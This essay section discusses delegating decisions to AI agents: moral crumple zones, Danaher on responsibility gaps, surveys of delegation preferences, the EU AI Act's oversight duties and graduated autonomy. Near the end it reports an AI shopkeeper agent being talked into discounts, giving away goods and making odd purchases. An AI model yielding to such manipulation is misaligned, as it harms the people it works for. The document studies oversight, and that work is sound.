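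She was writing about future machines, but her distinction between accepting an unpredictable technology and accepting that nobody is responsible for it holds up well. It shows that people can always assign responsibility, but not that they will assign it fairly.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. As Danaher describes her argument, the user of a self-driving system can end up with the blame for an accident while the companies that control the system escape it, even though users typically have no say in how the system works.

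Suppose a clerk in the university's travel office has to approve 300 of the agent's bookings a day. Each prompt shows a name, a price and an "approve" button, but not the dates of the conference. One booking is for the wrong month, and she approves it. There is no responsibility gap, because the log records her approval. But she could hardly have caught the mistake, and the people who designed the prompt and set her workload don't appear in the log.

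Adding a human approver can close a gap in responsibility by creating a crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for mistakes she had little power to prevent. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the clerk who approves the agent's booking has formal authority over it but very little real authority. A fair test is whether a careful person with her job, information and time would probably have stopped the mistake. If not, the office should either give her what she needs or stop naming her as the approver and take responsibility for the bookings itself.

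### Danaher's case for some gaps

Most writers on responsibility gaps want to close them or deny that they exist. Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome because they relieve people of tragic choices. A choice is tragic in his sense if meeting one moral obligation means leaving another unmet. His example is a physician who can save only one of two patients.

He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared such conflicts with conflicts of desire. If I think I married on a Friday and a calendar shows it was a Saturday, my old belief disappears. But if I want both a beach holiday and a summer in New York, and choose the beach, I may keep wishing I had gone to New York. Similarly, the physician may still feel that she failed the patient she didn't treat, even if she chose as well as anyone could.

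According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which spares them distress but depends on ignoring the truth. They can make the choice and live with it, which develops moral character but exposes them to guilt and unfair blame. Or they can pass the choice to someone else, who then bears the distress. To show how badly this can affect that person, he cites Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatising material so that other people don't have to.

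Danaher proposes passing some of these choices to machines, which can make them without suffering. The benefit depends on leaving the responsibility gap open. If everyone still holds the physician who used the machine responsible for the outcome, she is no better off than if she had made the choice herself.

He considers four objections:

- *A lottery would do.* Three sailors on a sinking raft that can hold two might draw lots. Danaher accepts this where the claims are evenly balanced, but a health service dividing money among hospitals has reasons to weigh and may want a machine that weighs them.
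- *Whoever delegates is still responsible.* The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources remain as responsible as if they had done it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is painful, as when two farmers take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. He also thinks that people often shouldn't bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place.
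- *Companies will hide behind machines.* Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, and their example is Facebook, which blamed a complex algorithm for antisemitic advertising categories. Danaher wants organisations to show openly, before they delegate, that the choice is tragic and that the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. He suggests insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.
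- *Machines make the trade-offs harder to ignore.* American courts used a program called COMPAS to score how likely defendants were to reoffend. The dispute over its fairness showed that no system can meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once, and a programmer has to choose between them explicitly. Danaher concedes that this can increase the burden, but says that designers can also build systems that don't reveal how they weigh the options.

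His reply to Di Nucci partly weakens his own case. If nobody should take the blame for a tragic choice, a hospital can stop blaming its physicians without buying a machine. The machine would still relieve physicians of the distress of choosing, which is a real but smaller benefit.

The last reply raises a more serious problem, because the people who lose from a tragic choice may want to know how it was made. A patient who doesn't get a ventilator has a strong interest in learning which considerations counted against him. A system that hides how it weighed them makes things easier for the physician by keeping that information from the patient.

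Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take account of the moral conflict. His argument doesn't cover the $450 ticket, because choosing between two fares isn't tragic. He also warns that people who delegate too readily may never develop moral judgement.

The researcher's choice between going to the conference and staying with her father might be tragic in Danaher's sense, but it is a poor candidate for delegation. Her father could reasonably be hurt to learn that software had made the decision, even if it decided that she should stay. She may owe it to him to face that choice herself. Danaher's argument for delegation seems stronger for public decisions about strangers, provided somebody can still explain them.

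### The value of deciding for oneself

As the father's case suggests, some choices are worth more to a person because she makes them herself. If an agent makes such a choice for her, she loses that added value, even if it chooses exactly what she would have chosen. This is a reason to leave these decisions with people even when errors and blame are not a concern. Writing a wedding speech is an obvious example, and choosing a subject to study may be another.

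*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence that people lose something when they delegate tasks to AI. In one study, people who published AI-written text felt less ownership of it. In another, young professionals felt less accomplishment when using ChatGPT removed the challenge from their work.

Deciding what to delegate is also a way of deciding for oneself. A researcher who lets an agent choose her hotel so that she can spend the evening with her father has used her judgement about what matters. If she insisted on making every small choice, she would have less time for the important ones. The value of making a choice also varies between people, since some travellers enjoy planning a route and others dread it. The argument for making one's own choices therefore supports a right to keep such decisions, but not a duty.

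### What people want to delegate

Wheeler and colleagues studied which tasks people would hand over to AI. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each participant answered questions about one randomly chosen scenario from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ranged from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

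Average scores were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Physical health, creative work and support at work all came out just below 2. The extremes show more than the averages:

| Area | Average (0 to 4) | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
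| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Personal finance has an average score, but more people than usual chose each extreme, so a product with one fixed level of autonomy for financial tasks would suit many of them badly.

The question asked people to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, and nearly a third still wanted it to do none of the emotional-support tasks. This gives some support to the argument about deciding for oneself. But they may have doubted that the AI would do those tasks well, and trust predicted the answers much better than worry about fulfilment did. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, went with a preference for automation 0.47 points higher, while each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with a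 preference only 0.08 points lower. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference.

Participants also described in their own words how they would want the AI to do a task. In about 66% of the usable answers, they asked for help or collaboration. In 48% they asked the AI to do the task itself, and in 26% they asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", where the agent does much of the work and a person stays involved, oversees it or has the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any.

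However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a final decision for the person. Other respondents may have taken this for granted, since nobody asked them about it directly. The figures are better evidence that people want to stay involved than that they want to approve what the agent does.

The participants probably liked AI more than the general public does. About 62% had a positive or very positive attitude toward it, and all of them had used it. They also judged imagined agents, so their answers don't show what they would do with real ones.

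Wheeler and colleagues describe a 2025 audit of paid work by Shao and colleagues, separate from the *Collaborative Gym* study, that covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an agent. On nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. Experts can judge whether a task needs a person, but workers may also care about interesting work, their skills and keeping their jobs, so the difference doesn't mean that workers were wrong about the technology.

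### Accountability and willingness to delegate

Stout, Dennis and Wells (2014) expected people to keep the decisions they will have to answer for, and tested this in *The Buck Stops There* with 94 graduate business students. The students read about TARA, an imagined agent that would book their travel to job interviews and record the expenses. In one version, TARA booked the trip by itself. In the other, it recommended an option and waited for approval. The descriptions also differed in how closely the university and employers would check the arrangements and whether students might have to justify them.

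Students were more willing to delegate to the version that waited for approval. They were also more willing if they trusted the agent, and trust had the largest effect. Students who felt more accountable for the arrangements were also more willing to delegate, although Stout and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

Stout and colleagues suggest that people may delegate to software because they can blame it if something goes wrong. A manager who blames a subordinate may look like a poor manager, but everyone knows that software has faults. If this is right, people could use agents to create responsibility gaps for themselves.

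The experiment didn't measure blame, so this remains a guess. Students who expected to justify their spending might also have found TARA useful because it kept records of expenses. The descriptions varied at random, but the analysis used how accountable each student said she felt. Students who felt more accountable may have differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that accountability makes people delegate. The finding about approval is firmer because the experiment randomly assigned each student a version of TARA.

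### What preferences can and cannot justify

If a decision mainly affects the person who makes it, her preference is a very good reason to follow it. A traveller who wants to choose her own seat doesn't have to prove she chooses better than an agent. Surveys can help developers pick sensible defaults, such as more autonomy for travel than for emotional support, as long as people can easily change them.

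A preference is a much weaker reason when it rests on a mistaken belief. Trust was the strongest predictor in both studies, and people can trust an agent that doesn't deserve it. If the researcher would stop delegating once she learned that her agent misreads dates, her willingness to delegate now is weak evidence of what she really wants.

One person's preference also can't settle whether to delegate a decision that mainly affects someone else. A manager may be happy to let an agent reject job applicants, but the applicants have more at stake and nobody asked them. The same applies to a physician who wants to delegate a patient's diagnosis. If Stout and colleagues are right about blame, a manager might even want to delegate a decision because it could hurt somebody.

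Average preferences can't settle such cases either. Even if 90% of applicants didn't mind an agent reading their applications, the other 10% might have good reasons for wanting a person to look at theirs. For these decisions, rules, and not only product settings, need to define what must stay with people.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets such rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products or because its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that books conference trips would probably not be high-risk, but one that helps manage employees could be.

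Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Suppose a university uses an agent to read job applications, arrange interviews and send rejections. The left column lists some of the things the Act says an overseer must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate. The right column shows why these could be difficult.

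| The overseer must be able to | Difficulty with the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour | It may handle hundreds of applications while she reads one |
| Interpret its output correctly | Its stated reasons may leave out what determined a rejection |
| Decide not to use its output, or override or reverse it | An applicant may have accepted another job after a mistaken rejection |
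| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Stopping halfway may leave some applicants with interviews and others unread |

The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The technical standards that should explain them in detail are also late, and Gardhouse and colleagues expected them by the end of 2026.

### Why the duties fit agents poorly

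Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow what a system is doing as it happens and stop or reverse it. But agents may act too fast for people to follow or stop, work with other agents, or take steps that nobody can undo. An emergency switch works only if its designers can specify in advance what should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to.

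The point about triggers applies to automatic switches. A person with a stop button doesn't need a list of triggers, although she does have to notice that something is wrong. A provider could also have the recruitment agent save every rejection as a draft until someone reviews it. This would slow the agent down, but a person could still prevent the irreversible step. If a provider can't make an agent stoppable, that may be a good reason to keep it out of recruitment, and doing so would serve the purpose of Article 14.

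They also criticise the Act for placing detailed duties on the company that provides a system and much lighter ones on the organisation that uses it, and this criticism is harder to answer. The provider must either build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisation to carry out. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks arise. It must also follow the provider's instructions, but Gardhouse and colleagues don't think this clearly obliges it to set up complex oversight measures. The university could therefore buy an agent that can hold every rejection for review and leave that feature switched off.

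The company selling the recruitment agent may also lack the information it needs to explain the agent's limits to the university. If the agent is built on another company's model, the seller needs to know how that model behaves, and Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act doesn't make model developers disclose enough.

A duty to provide an overseer can also create a crumple zone, where the overseer takes the blame for errors she had little chance to prevent. The person at the university might be competent, trained and formally able to reject any recommendation, yet have only 20 seconds for each application. Requiring an overseer to have authority helps only if the university also gives her enough time to use it.

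### Letting an agent earn its autonomy

The Act's categories depend mainly on what a system is for, while guidance written for agents is based more on individual actions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval. The triggers include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. Under this approach, the recruitment agent could sort applications freely but would need approval to reject anyone.

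Organisations can also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, an approach called graduated autonomy. This is sensible because it ties the agent's authority to evidence of how well it works.

It takes many actions to show that an agent rarely makes serious mistakes. If an agent has completed n independent actions without a serious mistake, its user can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 actions in a row without a serious mistake. No single traveller will see that many, but a company could pool the records of all its customers.

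Someone also has to detect the mistakes. If 2% of an agent's actions are bad and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, the recorded failure rate will be about 0.3%. Worse reviewers therefore make an agent appear ready for autonomy sooner. An organisation can reduce this error by thoroughly auditing a random sample, or by checking outcomes that are hard to miss, such as whether travellers arrived on the right day.

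A good record in one place may also mean little in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices. The first version lost money, partly because employees talked it into large discounts. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better there. The same system then moved to the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

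The vending machine agent's loss was small enough for everyone to learn from it. An agent that controls something more dangerous can't gain autonomy through the same trial and error, because its first serious mistake might cause unacceptable harm. For decisions with such high stakes, a clean record could justify fewer approval prompts within fixed limits, but it would be weak evidence for removing the limits.
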